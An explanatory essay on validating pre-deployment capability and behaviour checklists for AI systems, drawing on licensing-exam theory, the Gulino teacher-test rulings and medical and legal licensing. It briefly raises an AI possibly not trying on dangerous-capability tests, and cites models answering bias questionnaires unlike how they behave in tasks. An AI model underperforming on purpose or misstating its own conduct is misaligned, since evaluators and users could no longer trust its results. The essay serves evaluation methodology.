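# Validating capability and behaviour checklists used to approve AI systems before deployment

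## What pre-deployment checklists claim and what validating them means

A pre-deployment checklist is a list of capabilities or behaviours that a developer, outside auditor, business customer or public authority tests an AI system against before approving it for release or use. Each entry names something the system must be able to do, must be unable to do, or must reliably do or refuse. A certification is an approval issued as a formal statement that the system meets a specified standard. Licensure means that the law requires such a statement before anyone may practise, as it does for lawyers and doctors.

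AI test results already have legal consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which uses benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) to help decide whether a model counts as a systemic risk. Developers of models in that class take on considerably more duties, but the classification may mean little if the benchmarks do not track the risk.

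A reviewer who approves a customer service system because it handled 194 of 200 test conversations correctly is drawing a conclusion about conversations it has not yet had. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test result for a stated use, and validating a checklist means collecting and weighing that evidence. Most of the theory comes from psychologists and examiners who had to defend tests of people.

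### Three kinds of entry

In a hypothetical example, a broadband company plans to use an AI agent for customer chat. The agent is a language model with access to customer accounts and to the software that pays refunds. The company's checklist includes a required ability, which is working out the refund a customer is due under the company's terms. It also includes a dangerous ability that the agent must lack, which is finding and exploiting a security flaw in the payment software. Finally, it includes a behaviour, which is handing any refund over £50 to a human, however hard the customer pleads.

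The refund calculation and the break-in are capability items, which describe what the system can do. The £50 limit is a behaviour item, which describes what the system does when it has a choice. If the payment software itself blocks anything above £50, the agent has no choice to make, so a test of the limit shows only that the block works.

One success shows that the agent can calculate a refund under the test conditions, provided the testers have ruled out luck and a leaked answer. Failure is much harder to interpret. An agent that does not break into the payment software may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. It may also have failed by chance. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will fail all of 100 independent attempts about 37 per cent of the time.

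A case from sociology illustrates why failure to do a task doesn't by itself show that the task is impossible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) examines the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict six outcomes in the lives of American 15-year-olds and their households, including school grades and material hardship, from a long-running survey. The organisers received 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best reported score for any outcome was 0.23. Concluding from these scores that life outcomes are unpredictable requires two further conditions. The models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best entry to come close to the best possible one, and the poor scores must not result from something the survey failed to measure. The contest had 4,242 families and 12,942 recorded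 features, which is very little data for so many features, and later interviews with 40 of the families revealed influences that the survey had missed. The paper draws a narrower conclusion, that accuracy is very likely to be low with the data typically available.

The same two conditions apply to the break-in entry. "The agent cannot exploit the payment software" needs evidence that competent people tried widely different ways to elicit the ability, and that nothing in the set-up hid it. Without that evidence, the company can write only that one team, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, did not get the agent to do it.

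Similarly, no number of correct refusals can prove that the agent keeps to its £50 limit, though a single £500 payout would disprove it. Testers can only put an upper bound on how often the agent breaches the limit, and only for the kinds of pressure they applied.

### From a test result to an approval

Licensing boards have been defending this step for decades. Michael Kane, then research director of the National Conference of Bar Examiners in the United States, set out their reasoning in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner in 2005. He first explains why boards do not use two more direct approaches. The first is to watch candidates do real legal work. Because people's performance varies a great deal from one task to the next, a board would need to watch many tasks, in settings where mistakes harm clients. The National Board of Medical Examiners had tried something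 similar in medicine. After three years of work on a bedside examination, it found that two observers who rated the same student in different situations agreed no more often than chance. The second approach is to treat the score as a forecast of later performance. This requires a sound measure of how well lawyers serve their clients, which nobody has. Candidates who fail also never practise, so nobody can check the forecasts about them.

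Boards therefore test competencies whose absence would put clients at risk. These skills are "necessary, but not sufficient". In Kane's example, knowing contract law does not make a lawyer a good negotiator, but a lawyer who doesn't know it endangers clients. Kane adds in *Reflections on Bar Examining* that a licence does not guarantee excellent work and is not meant to predict how well its holder will perform.

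Even this modest claim depends on a chain of inferences. A validity argument consists of that chain and the evidence for each link. Kane's chain for the bar examination goes from the answers to a score, from the score to the candidate's competence, and from competence to readiness for practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt his later work to machine learning, splitting the chain into more links and attaching conditions to them. The chain for the broadband company's refund entry is as follows.

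The observed result is that the agent handles 194 of 200 scripted refund conversations correctly, or 97 per cent, against a pass mark of 95 per cent. This result already depends on someone's judgement, because the conversations are marked against an answer key, and an error in the key becomes an error in the result.

The result on the 200 conversations generalises to every refund conversation the testers might have written if the agent has not met the conversations before, the testers drew them fairly from a defined pool, and there are enough of them. With 200, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 94 to 99 per cent for the true score, which includes the pass mark. Kane's *What the Bar Examination Must Achieve* presents a dialogue about a candidate in this position. One speaker says the score only estimates a "true" score over all possible repetitions, and the other replies that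 the man sat the test on the day and passed. Kane regards the two views as complementary. A board has to decide on the score it has, but it can still ask how often such decisions would change if the test were repeated.

The test may not measure the property the entry names, which is applying the company's refund terms. Suppose that every scripted customer quotes the clause that applies. The agent then needs only to do arithmetic, so its 97 per cent score measures only arithmetic. The scoring rule can cause the same problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that gave full marks if the correct label appeared anywhere among a program's five guesses. A program could label a picture of a miniature schnauzer as a miniature schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and get full marks. Similarly, if the company's testers check only the final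 sum, an agent can misinform the customer before reaching it and still get full marks.

**Performance in use.** Real customers write in fragments, lose their temper, attach screenshots and come back three days later. The company needs evidence that the agent still performs well with them, because a skill shown in tidy scripts may not carry over. The agent could also know the terms perfectly and still abandon them when a customer keeps arguing, a possibility that Kane's distinction between competence and good practice allows for.

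**The decision to approve.** An accurate forecast does not settle whether to launch. At 10,000 refund conversations a month, an error rate of 3 per cent means 300 wrong answers, which the company must weigh against the errors and waiting times of its present service. Following Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka require the decision rule to reflect what is at stake, treat subgroups fairly and have no bad effects on the wider system. If most of the 300 wrong answers go to customers who write poor English, the rule fails the fairness condition even though the average error rate is still 3 per cent.

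Kane compares such a chain to a bridge that has to close if one span fails, so the practical advice is to look for the weakest link. In the refund case, more test conversations would reduce the sampling error but would not fix the problem of scripts that quote the clause.

Wrongly inferring inability from a low score has the opposite effect on the break-in entry from the one it has in licensing. Kane's licensing boards infer from a low score that a candidate lacks competence, and he grants that this inference is fallible. When it is wrong on a bar exam, a capable candidate is kept out of the profession (a false fail). For a dangerous ability, approval depends on a low score, so the same mistake releases a system that should have been held back (a false pass). Bar examiners can also count on candidates to try, which evaluators can't assume of an AI system.

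Boards assess conduct differently from knowledge. Kane describes separate character and fitness checks that look for a record of serious misconduct, such as a felony or a lie about a significant matter. Boards use these checks only to catch people whose past marks them as a clear risk, and do not expect them to predict conduct accurately. A new AI system has little past to inspect, so the company has to get its evidence about the £50 limit from tests, which the legal profession chose not to use for assessing conduct.

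### Validity and reliability

Specialists sort the evidence for the chain under a few headings.

| Term | Meaning | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | How well the list and its tests cover the work or hazards they stand for | Do the test conversations include house moves, late fees and disputed contracts? |
| Construct validity | Whether a test measures the property whose name it bears | Does the refund test measure use of the terms, or arithmetic? |
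| Criterion validity (predictive validity if the outcome comes later) | Whether test results agree with an outcome that matters | Do versions with higher scores make fewer refund errors with real customers? |
| Reliability | How far a repeat of the test would give the same result | Would the agent score close to 97 per cent on another 200 conversations? |

Licensing boards decide what a test should contain by starting from a job analysis, a systematic study of what a job involves. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning, while a criterion is a property that a tester can count. Salaudeen and colleagues add external validity, which is whether results carry over to other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the test. They find gaps in current AI evaluation for every type of validity on their list, which does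 not include reliability.

A test can be repeatable and still invalid. Suppose the agent answers 97 per cent of formally worded requests correctly and 80 per cent of those in slang. A test written entirely in formal English will return 97 per cent every week, but if half the customers write in slang, the agent's true accuracy is 88.5 per cent.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe the general form of the problem. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of testing, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, φ = θ + ε. The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability, so it cancels out over enough repetitions of the test. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption is tolerable for people but bad for language models, whose scores shift systematically with the wording of the question, the settings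 of the model and the preceding context. They add a term for each of these influences, writing the score as φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε. Repeating the test under fixed conditions removes only ε, so the other influences remain in the average score and can be mistaken for ability.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test can give fairly repeatable results without being valid. The researchers gave 17 language models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and then set them everyday tasks that might reveal the same attitudes: writing reference letters for men and women, suggesting neighbourhoods to white and Black home-seekers, and advising on personal dilemmas. Reliability was moderate. Most models were about as consistent as human respondents when the researchers reworded the items, but many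 were less consistent when they reversed the order of the answer options, and one model kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Scores on the different questionnaires were also related much as they are in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism.

In the tasks, however, questionnaire scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so the models that behaved with the most bias tended to score as the least prejudiced. Jung and colleagues suspect that a blunt question about women or race triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. They used a single task for each trait, and their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the mismatch may differ for other tasks and newer models. The mismatch is a problem for checklists whatever its size. A company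 that tested the £50 limit by asking the agent whether it would ever exceed it could get a stable answer, and agreement from a second questionnaire, and still know nothing about what the agent pays out.

By this definition, validity belongs to a use of a result, not to the checklist or the test. The broadband company's 97 per cent may support approval for household accounts but give no support for business contracts, even though the test conversations are the same. Salaudeen and colleagues make the same point with International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A system that solves them can probably solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but the same score is weak evidence for human-level reasoning, because that claim goes much further beyond what was measured.

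Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original method, programs scored about 11 to 14 per cent worse but ranked in the same order. The old scores were good evidence of which program was better, but poor evidence of how often any of them would err. Such a benchmark may be enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but it can fail when a system must meet a pass mark of 95, because approval then depends on the score itself.

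A rival account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka associate with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, treats validity as a feature of the instrument rather than of its uses. Under this account, the property being measured has to cause the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's covering what validity is and the argument-based account covering how to argue for it. The argument-based account is more useful for approvals because an authority has to defend a decision as well as an instrument.

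### Whether concepts built for people fit AI systems

The main objection to applying this theory to AI systems is that it was developed for humans. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) raised this objection early for personality questionnaires, which researchers had begun giving to chatbots. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) makes it most forcefully, arguing that a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may return a number, but the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and weight questions by studying how a particular human population answers them. Language models do not belong to that population, and the trait being tested may not exist in them in any comparable form.

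The missing property is called measurement invariance. A test is invariant for a group if, among test-takers with the same level of the trait behind the answers, belonging to the group makes no difference to how they answer. Formally, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait, y is its level and g is the group. Psychologists check for invariance before they compare, say, speakers of two languages, because without it people with equal scores may have different levels of the trait.

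Sühr and colleagues also show how easily a model can score like a human by accident. Personality questionnaires usually include reversed items, for which agreement counts against the trait. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones, which averages 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one reference sample run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would score like a typical person even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

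They call one of the dangers false certification. They argue that reports of language models passing the bar examination encouraged misplaced trust, and they cite three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for filing invented cases that an AI tool had produced. They do not show that the lawyers relied on the tool because of the examination result. But Kane's reasoning explains why that result should not have reassured anyone. The bar examination samples critical skills in people who have also been through years of legal education and a character check, and its questions were not designed to test whether a candidate makes up precedents.

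The reply is to use psychologists' methods without their human tests. Sühr and colleagues themselves propose defining properties along which AI systems actually differ, writing items for them, and validating the result by the procedures psychologists use. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models, but they defend applying the validity argument to AI, which makes no assumption about minds. Jo and Wilson keep the statistical models and add terms for the ways AI errors differ from human ones.

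This answers the objection only partly. Calibrating a test requires a population, and nobody has settled what a population of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them descended from a few originals, and that researchers still disagree about whether a single model is more like one person or a group of people. The result also depends on the choice of theory. When Jo and Wilson tested seven models, one had the same accuracy on two tasks, but a method that accounts for question difficulty rated its ability lower on the task with easier questions. But testers can do things with a model that examiners can't do with a person, such as asking it the same question a thousand times with one word changed.

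How much the objection matters depends on the checklist entry. A tester can count violations of "Pays no refund above £50 without human approval" without a theory of the agent's character, though the company still needs evidence that the count would hold with other customers and other wording. "Shows good judgement with vulnerable customers" describes a trait, so the objection applies in full. The company would have to say what good judgement means in a language model and what would count as evidence against it. It will often do better to list the acts it wants, such as offering a payment plan before cutting off a customer who mentions illness, and then defend the claim that those acts cover its concerns.

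## How certification by competency list failed and was corrected in other professions

From 1993, anyone who wanted a permanent licence to teach in New York City's public schools had to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test, or LAST. New York State had commissioned the test because it believed that every competent teacher, from kindergarten to advanced chemistry, needs a basic understanding of the liberal arts and sciences. Black and Latino applicants sued in 1996. Over the next nineteen years, federal judges in the case, known as Gulino, examined how the makers of three successive tests had chosen their content. British vocational training, American medicine and the American bar have faced related problems, though the public record is seldom as detailed.

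### New York's first two teacher tests

The applicants sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. They could make an initial case by showing that the test had a disparate impact, which federal agencies generally infer when a group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. A test with unequal pass rates can still be lawful, but the employer must prove that it is job related by showing that its designers validated it properly.

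In June 2015, Judge Kimba Wood of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled on the LAST-2, the second version of the test. Her opinion, *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (Wood, 2015), traces the test to a state task force that decided in 1988 that all teachers should have a basic understanding of the liberal arts. Nothing in its report showed that the members had studied what teachers do at work. The state then hired a testing company, National Evaluation Systems, to turn the recommendation into a test.

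For the LAST-2, the company's staff revised the first version's outline and consulted documents about the liberal arts courses that New York colleges required. They settled on five areas, including historical awareness and written expression, and divided each into objectives, such as using mathematical reasoning to reach logical conclusions. Two committees of educators reviewed the outline, and the company then asked 500 teachers how important each objective was to their job. It received 320 replies, plus 45 from a separate survey of 181 college faculty members. The respondents considered every objective at least somewhat important and most very important. The company wrote questions, tried them out and convened a panel to advise on the pass mark, and the test came into use in February 2004.

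The company used committees, surveys and pilot questions, but James Outtz, the court-appointed neutral expert, found that it had never identified a single task that teachers perform. Wood agreed, and called the job analysis "wholly deficient". The company had asked teachers to rate only the skills it had already chosen, so their answers could not show how those skills compared with any others. In her example, reading comprehension has an importance of 9, logical reasoning 4 and leadership 20. A survey that asks only about the first two will make reading look very important, without showing that leadership matters more than twice as much.

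Wood applied a five-part test that an appeals court had devised in 1980 for a police examination. An exam's makers must have carried out a suitable job analysis and built the exam with reasonable competence. The exam's content must be related to the job and representative of it, and the scoring must usefully select people who can do the job better. The LAST-2 failed all five parts because its job analysis was inadequate and the other four parts depend on that analysis. For example, the panel advising on the pass mark used a method that Outtz considered typical, but it was estimating how a barely competent teacher would score when nobody had established what a competent teacher has to do.

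The test also had a construct validity problem. State officials maintained that it covered specific content, such as mathematics, art and geography. Wood read several versions and found that the questions required little outside knowledge. They tested reading comprehension, logical thinking and problem solving, using passages about art or science. This raised the standard of proof, because the appeals court had held that tests of more general abilities need more rigorous evidence, partly because such tests often favour people familiar with the dominant culture. The same sliding scale would be sensible for an AI checklist. An entry on calculating refunds needs less evidence than one on "reasoning", which is easy to include without any because it is relevant to almost everything.

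The survey was also too small. Only 24 of the teachers who replied were Black and 10 were Latino. State officials answered that the proportions were close to those in the teaching workforce, which was roughly true. But Wood's objection was that too few minority teachers had replied to show whether they saw the job differently.

On their first attempts, Black and Latino applicants passed the LAST-2 at 54 to 75 per cent of the rate for white applicants. State officials wanted to count each applicant's best attempt, but Outtz and Wood preferred to count the first, because people who have to retake a test lose time and seniority. *Gulino v. The Board of Education of the City of New York*, a web page by the Center for Constitutional Rights, an advocacy group, reports that between 8,000 and 15,000 teachers were demoted, were dismissed, or lost pay and benefits.

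Nobody knows how many of the people who failed would have taught well, and Wood did not find that they would have. She allowed that all teachers might need some knowledge of the liberal arts, but her point was that a court may not assume they do. Under Title VII, the employer had to produce the evidence to settle the matter, and that evidence did not exist.

The gap took a long time to emerge. The parties spent about six years on discovery, in which each side obtains the other's documents. A trial of more than eight weeks followed in 2003, and the first judge, Constance Baker Motley, upheld the original LAST. An appeals court sent the case back in 2006 because she had not applied the five-part test. Wood ruled against the original LAST in 2012, eight years after the state had replaced it. The state had also retired the LAST-2 by the time she ruled against it.

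### The test that survived in court

Two months later, a second opinion in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (Wood, 2015) upheld the next test, the Academic Literacy Skills Test (ALST). Candidates read passages, answered multiple-choice questions about them and wrote short essays comparing two texts. Pearson, which had bought National Evaluation Systems, developed the test after New York won almost $697 million from a federal school reform programme. As part of the reforms, the state had adopted detailed teaching standards and the Common Core standards for what pupils should learn.

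Pearson derived the test's content from these documents. Under the Common Core, for instance, pupils should cite evidence for what a text says explicitly, and the ALST tested whether a teacher can determine what a text says explicitly. A state official testified that teachers of every subject had to build these literacy skills into their lessons. Wood considered it reasonable to require teachers to have the skills they must teach. She also accepted the standards in place of an ordinary job analysis, because the reforms were changing the job and working teachers could not yet have described the new version.

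Outtz disagreed, concluding that Pearson had not properly validated this test either. He mostly criticized a separate job analysis by a subcontractor, the Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO). That analysis was much larger than the LAST-2 survey but still left the main question open. Wood accepted that it was flawed but held that the standards made the flaws irrelevant.

State officials had chosen the examinations, and Pearson had drafted the ALST's outline, before HumRRO began to study teachers' tasks. Two Pearson employees trained by HumRRO drew up a list of 101 tasks from documents, and a panel of 25 educators revised it to 105. HumRRO then invited 7,033 teachers to rate the tasks and received 1,655 usable replies. A fifth of the respondents wrote that at least one critical task was missing. HumRRO decided that most of their suggestions duplicated existing entries or described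 skills instead of tasks, but it found ten tasks that the list did not cover well, including managing pupils with behavioural problems, supporting families in distress and grading work. It recommended adding them to future surveys but did not change the existing list.

Nine educators then judged whether "Reading" and "Writing to Sources" were needed for each task. HumRRO linked a skill to a task if at least three-quarters of the educators judged it necessary. Reading met this threshold for 66 tasks and writing for 61. Each skill met it for 20 of the 34 tasks that HumRRO had classed as critical based on their importance and frequency.

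The exercise had a serious weakness because HumRRO had not asked the group to link the specific skills in the test, such as anticipating a counterclaim, to school jobs. That would have taken too much work. Wood remarked that calling an exam a test of reading and writing is about as informative as calling it a test of "thinking". Most jobs in a school involve reading, but HumRRO had no data on whether they involve the particular kind of reading that decides who passes.

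Wood warned that the case might be one of a kind. Written descriptions of a job are usually incomplete or out of date, and she expected most future tests to need information from people who do the work. Her ruling is therefore modest evidence that the ALST was valid, particularly since the expert she had relied on in June disagreed with it. The ruling does establish that an authority with detailed control over a job can sometimes derive a test from its own rules. A company that sets a £50 refund limit for an AI agent can do the same, because its rule makes the limit part of the agent's job. The rule doesn't show that the limit is what customers most need, or that the company has thought of everything else they need.

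She also objected that the city's Board of Education was liable to the applicants although it had played no part in making the tests. To her knowledge, the Board had received no information about their validation outside the lawsuit, and it could have lost about $7.5 billion a year in state funding if it hired uncertified teachers. The state had left the case because an appeals court held that it was not the teachers' employer. The law may well treat AI products differently, but a business that relies on a developer's checklist without being able to see the validation work is in a similar practical position.

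Pass rates on the ALST differed by race. Chalkbeat's *New York’s newest literacy test for aspiring teachers gets judge’s OK* (2015) gives 2014 figures of 75 per cent for white candidates, 56 per cent for Hispanic candidates and 48 per cent for Black candidates, from state data that officials declined to confirm. Education Next quotes a New York Times report with first-attempt rates of 64, 46 and 41 per cent for the same year. In both sets, the Black pass rate is 64 per cent of the white one, well below the four-fifths benchmark. The parties disputed whether to count everyone who sat the test or only those who had completed a teacher training programme. Wood did not have to decide whether the test had a disparate impact, because she found that it was job related, which settled the case.

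Less than two years after the ruling, the state dropped the ALST. According to WNYC's *NY Drops Literacy Skills Test for Teacher Certification* (2017), 61 per cent of candidates had passed over three years, and a task force considered the test expensive and duplicative. The New York State Education Department (2017) announced that it would look into adding literacy to another examination that candidates already took. These objections could be correct without contradicting Wood's finding. A test may cover something the job requires and still add too little to the other tests to be worth its cost. A checklist for AI systems also needs to be checked for redundant entries, since each one adds another chance of wrongly failing a system.

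### Longer lists in British vocational training

New York's test makers chose what to test without studying the work. Britain's National Vocational Qualifications were based on the work itself, but had a different problem. Their designers divided each occupation into units, the units into elements and the elements into performance criteria, then added statements specifying the range of circumstances in which a candidate had to meet the criteria. An assessor, often at the candidate's workplace, checked the evidence against each statement. A candidate who met them all was officially competent in the occupation.

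The education researcher Alison Wolf argued that the precision of competency standards was an illusion. Two assessors could read even a carefully worded standard differently, and the detail added to prevent this needed interpreting too. The lists grew long, and assessors still had to rely on their own judgement. Another researcher, Alan Smithers, criticised the vocational qualifications based on these standards for neglecting the knowledge and theory behind the tasks. The National Council for Vocational Qualifications, which oversaw the system, held that competent performance was itself evidence of the underlying knowledge, and that assessors could ask questions where it left gaps. A later official review nevertheless called for plainer standards and stronger outside checks on assessment.

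Wolf's objection applies directly to AI checklists, where a natural remedy for a vague entry is to split it into narrower ones. Suppose the broadband company replaces "handles complaints well" with twenty narrower entries, including "explains the refund clearly". Two reviewers can still disagree about "clearly". The company will learn more by having both mark the same conversations and checking how often they disagree than by writing a twenty-first entry. Smithers's objection is harder to meet, because an agent may perform every listed task correctly in familiar cases and still lack what it needs for an unfamiliar one.

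### Whether content is enough

Wood didn't ask in either of the 2015 rulings for data on how well people who passed or failed the tests went on to teach. Most specialists in licensing would say she didn't need to. Mehrens (1990) sets out their case in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests*. Like Kane, he holds that a licensing test is meant to keep out incompetent practitioners, not to predict success, and he concludes that content validity is the most appropriate kind of evidence for such a test.

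In defending licensing tests, Mehrens borrows a distinction between competence, performance and effectiveness. A teacher's competence is what she knows and can do. Her performance is what she does in a particular job, which also depends on the setting. Her effectiveness is the result for her pupils, which depends on how they respond. A licensing test measures part of her competence, so Mehrens accepts that passing does not guarantee good teaching but considers this complaint irrelevant.

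He also uses the word "necessary" carefully, because very few single pieces of knowledge are indispensable to any profession. If a test contained only indispensable ones, the pass mark would have to be 100 per cent. No teacher needs to be able to spell any particular word, but someone who spells badly enough should not have a teaching licence. A spelling test can identify such people by sampling words, even if no single word on it is essential. The same reasoning supports a test that samples refund conversations. It doesn't apply to the £50 limit, because the company cares about each breach and not about a general level of skill.

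Much of Mehrens's argument is that the alternatives to testing are poor. Performance is as hard to measure in teaching as in law, and he cites research in which administrators' ratings of teachers clustered at the top of the scale and did not correlate with other measures. Only a few states trained the people who judged teachers, usually for half a day, whereas livestock judges in Arizona ordinarily took a year of courses and the American Kennel Club required ten years of documented experience from its judges. Mehrens thinks reasonable people should doubt a teacher's excellent ratings if she fails a test on the subject she teaches. He also points out that nobody had done a job analysis for course requirements such as "four hours of mathematics", which many critics of testing seemed content to keep.

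The researcher Hecht argued in 1979 that studies of whether test scores predict performance at work come closest to the stated purpose of licensing. If a board claims to protect the public, the public is entitled to ask whether it does. Benjamin Shimberg, a specialist in licensing, replied that predicting success at work is not part of a board's function. Kane saw little reason to expect that higher scores would go with better work among people who had all passed, but he granted that it would be relevant to know whether passing and failing matched later competence and incompetence. Finding out would require letting people who had failed the test practise anyway, which he thought might be unethical and probably illegal in many professions.

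Shimberg's reply seems too quick. Hecht could ask a board whether people below the pass mark do more harm than people above it, without asking it to predict who would excel. A board that answers "we can't know" has admitted that its main claim rests on expert judgement. Expert judgement may be the best available basis for a decision, but its quality then matters a great deal. Mehrens himself thought the case for testing subject knowledge was close to self-evident, the case for testing teaching methods or basic skills was weaker, and the case for testing general knowledge was the weakest. He asked whether an adequate teacher must have a good general education. New York commissioned the LAST in the year his chapter appeared, and the test's makers never investigated that question.

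*Practice Analysis* (Knapp and Knapp, 1995) reports that by the mid-1990s courts and measurement experts agreed that content validity was the most relevant kind of evidence for licensing examinations, and boards rarely had to produce any other kind. It also cites a warning from two specialists, Smith and Hambleton, that courts had been less demanding than the profession's own standards. An examination could therefore survive a legal challenge and still fall short of those standards. The ALST is nearly an example, since the court upheld it despite listing faults in its job analysis that might have invalidated another test.

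The US National Research Council reviewed teacher licensing tests in 2001 and found little evidence on whether they separated teachers who were competent in the classroom from those who were not. Such evidence was still scarce after fifteen years of wider testing that followed the state programmes of the 1980s.

A related dispute in psychology shows why a test's resemblance to the job is not enough to validate it. In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), the psychologist David McClelland argued that the evidence that intelligence tests predict success in life was weak, and that testers should instead sample the skills a job involves, as a driving test does. Barrett and Depinet replied in 1991 that general ability tests did predict performance at work, and that McClelland's competency tests had no comparable evidence behind them. If they were right, the LAST-2, the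 test in the Gulino case, may have predicted teaching performance to some degree because it turned out to measure reading and reasoning, even though its makers had not shown that its content belonged to the job. It may equally have predicted nothing, and nobody collected the data needed to find out.

### Evidence from medicine and law

Medical examiners have been more willing to look for evidence that scores predict results in practice. In *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores*, Boulet (2019) accepts Kane's chain of inferences and counts a link between scores and results in practice as some of the most compelling evidence for it. He comments on a study of the licensing examination for American osteopathic doctors, in which scores on a set of subject tests explained 68 per cent of the variation in licensing scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.82.

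Boulet calls the correlation between scores on the two examinations arguably weak evidence. The examinations had the same format, overlapping content and the same development process, and students took them at about the same time. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on another. The result was useful because unrelated scores would have cast doubt on one or both tests, but it is little evidence of how well the students would treat patients. The same caution applies when a developer supports one AI benchmark by showing that its scores correlate with those from another of the same type.

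He acknowledges the obstacles to doing better. Records of patients and disciplinary action are hard to obtain. Doctors work in teams, in hospitals of different sizes, and with patients whose illnesses vary in severity, so it is hard to attribute a death or a recovery to one person. He still expects a positive relationship, because an examination of what doctors should know ought to have some relation to how they practise.

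Two studies found a link between doctors' examination scores and later outcomes. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed doctors who had taken Canada's clinical skills examination and found that those with lower communication scores later attracted more complaints to the medical authorities. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied graduates of foreign medical schools working in American hospitals and found that patients of doctors with higher scores on a written licensing examination had lower mortality. These results suggest that such research is feasible, but they don't show that the pass mark was in the right place, because everyone in both studies had a licence.

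The Canadian result is not direct evidence for the American clinical skills examination, USMLE Step 2 CS, in which medical students examined actors trained to play patients. A pass was meant to show that a student could take a history, examine a patient and communicate well enough to practise under supervision. Nearly all students from American schools passed, and critics argued that the fee and travel cost too much to justify identifying the few who failed. The sponsors suspended the examination during the pandemic and abandoned it in 2021, more because of cost and practicality than because of any finding that its scores were invalid. The Canadian result suggests that a test of this kind can measure something that matters to patients. Its value then depends on how many unsafe candidates it catches that other checks would miss.

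Validation is harder in law. Researchers have compared bar examination results with ratings of lawyers' effectiveness and with disciplinary records, but disciplinary records are an imperfect measure of competence. A lawyer who steals from clients may know the law well, and one who gives bad advice may never come before a disciplinary board. The redesigned bar examination of 2026 gives more room to practical skills such as advising clients and negotiating, which addresses a complaint about the old exam's content. Nobody can know whether it selects better lawyers until those who pass have practised for some years.

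### How missing failures shrink a correlation

Boulet mentions that the population in any such study is "homogenized", because people who fail do not practise. This makes the correlation between scores and later work lower than it would be among all candidates, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If a researcher can observe only people with fairly similar scores, the differences between those scores explain less of the variation in their work, because all the other influences on it remain.

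Suppose the correlation between scores and a measure of performance is 0.20 among people who passed, and scores are twice as widely spread among all candidates. If the total variance of performance among those who passed is 1, the scores account for 0.04 of it (the square of 0.20) and other influences for 0.96. Among all candidates, the doubled spread multiplies the scores' contribution by four, to 0.16, while other influences stay at 0.96. The scores then account for 0.16 of a total of 1.12, or about 14 per cent, and the correlation among all candidates is the square root of that, 0.38.

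The general formula is R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)). R is the estimated correlation among all candidates, r is the correlation among the people observed, and u is the spread of scores among all candidates divided by the spread among those observed. With r = 0.20 and u = 2, R is 0.40/√1.12, or 0.38.

A factor of two is a large correction to assume. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone above the pass mark goes on to practise, the size of the correction depends on the pass rate.

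| Share of candidates who pass | Spread among all candidates relative to passers | An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 61 per cent (the ALST's rate) | 1.53 | 0.30 |
| 27 per cent | 2.00 | 0.38 |

Correcting for range restriction therefore makes little difference for an examination that nearly everyone passes. If its scores barely predict performance among the people who pass, the absence of those who failed can't explain much of that weakness. Admission to medical or law school has already narrowed the range of ability, but the examination is supposed to protect the public from incompetent candidates among those who take it.

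The correction also makes two assumptions about people who failed the test, whose work nobody has observed. It assumes that performance keeps falling with scores along the same straight line below the pass mark, and that other influences on performance vary as much there as they do above it. Kane's account of licensing gives a reason to doubt the first assumption. If the tested skills are necessary but not sufficient, performance may drop steeply below some level and hardly change above it. In that case the correction will underestimate how much the test matters. If the people who failed would have worked about as well as those who narrowly passed, it will overestimate it. A researcher cannot tell which of these is happening from data on the passers alone.

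Even if the value of 0.38 were correct, it would not show that the pass mark was in the right place or how many of the candidates who failed should have passed. Licensing boards would have to observe candidates on both sides of the mark to find out, which they can rarely do. A company testing an AI agent can do this more easily by running the versions it rejected on copies of real customer conversations, with the payment system disconnected, and comparing their errors with those of the version it approved.

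## Drawing up the list and checking what it leaves out

Before the broadband company can compare versions of its agent, it has to decide what to test them on. It starts by stating what the approval will and won't cover. It then analyses the agent's work and its hazards, drafts checklist entries, asks experts to rate them and decides how much of the test each should take up. Finally, it checks the draft against a source it hasn't already used and records what it left out.

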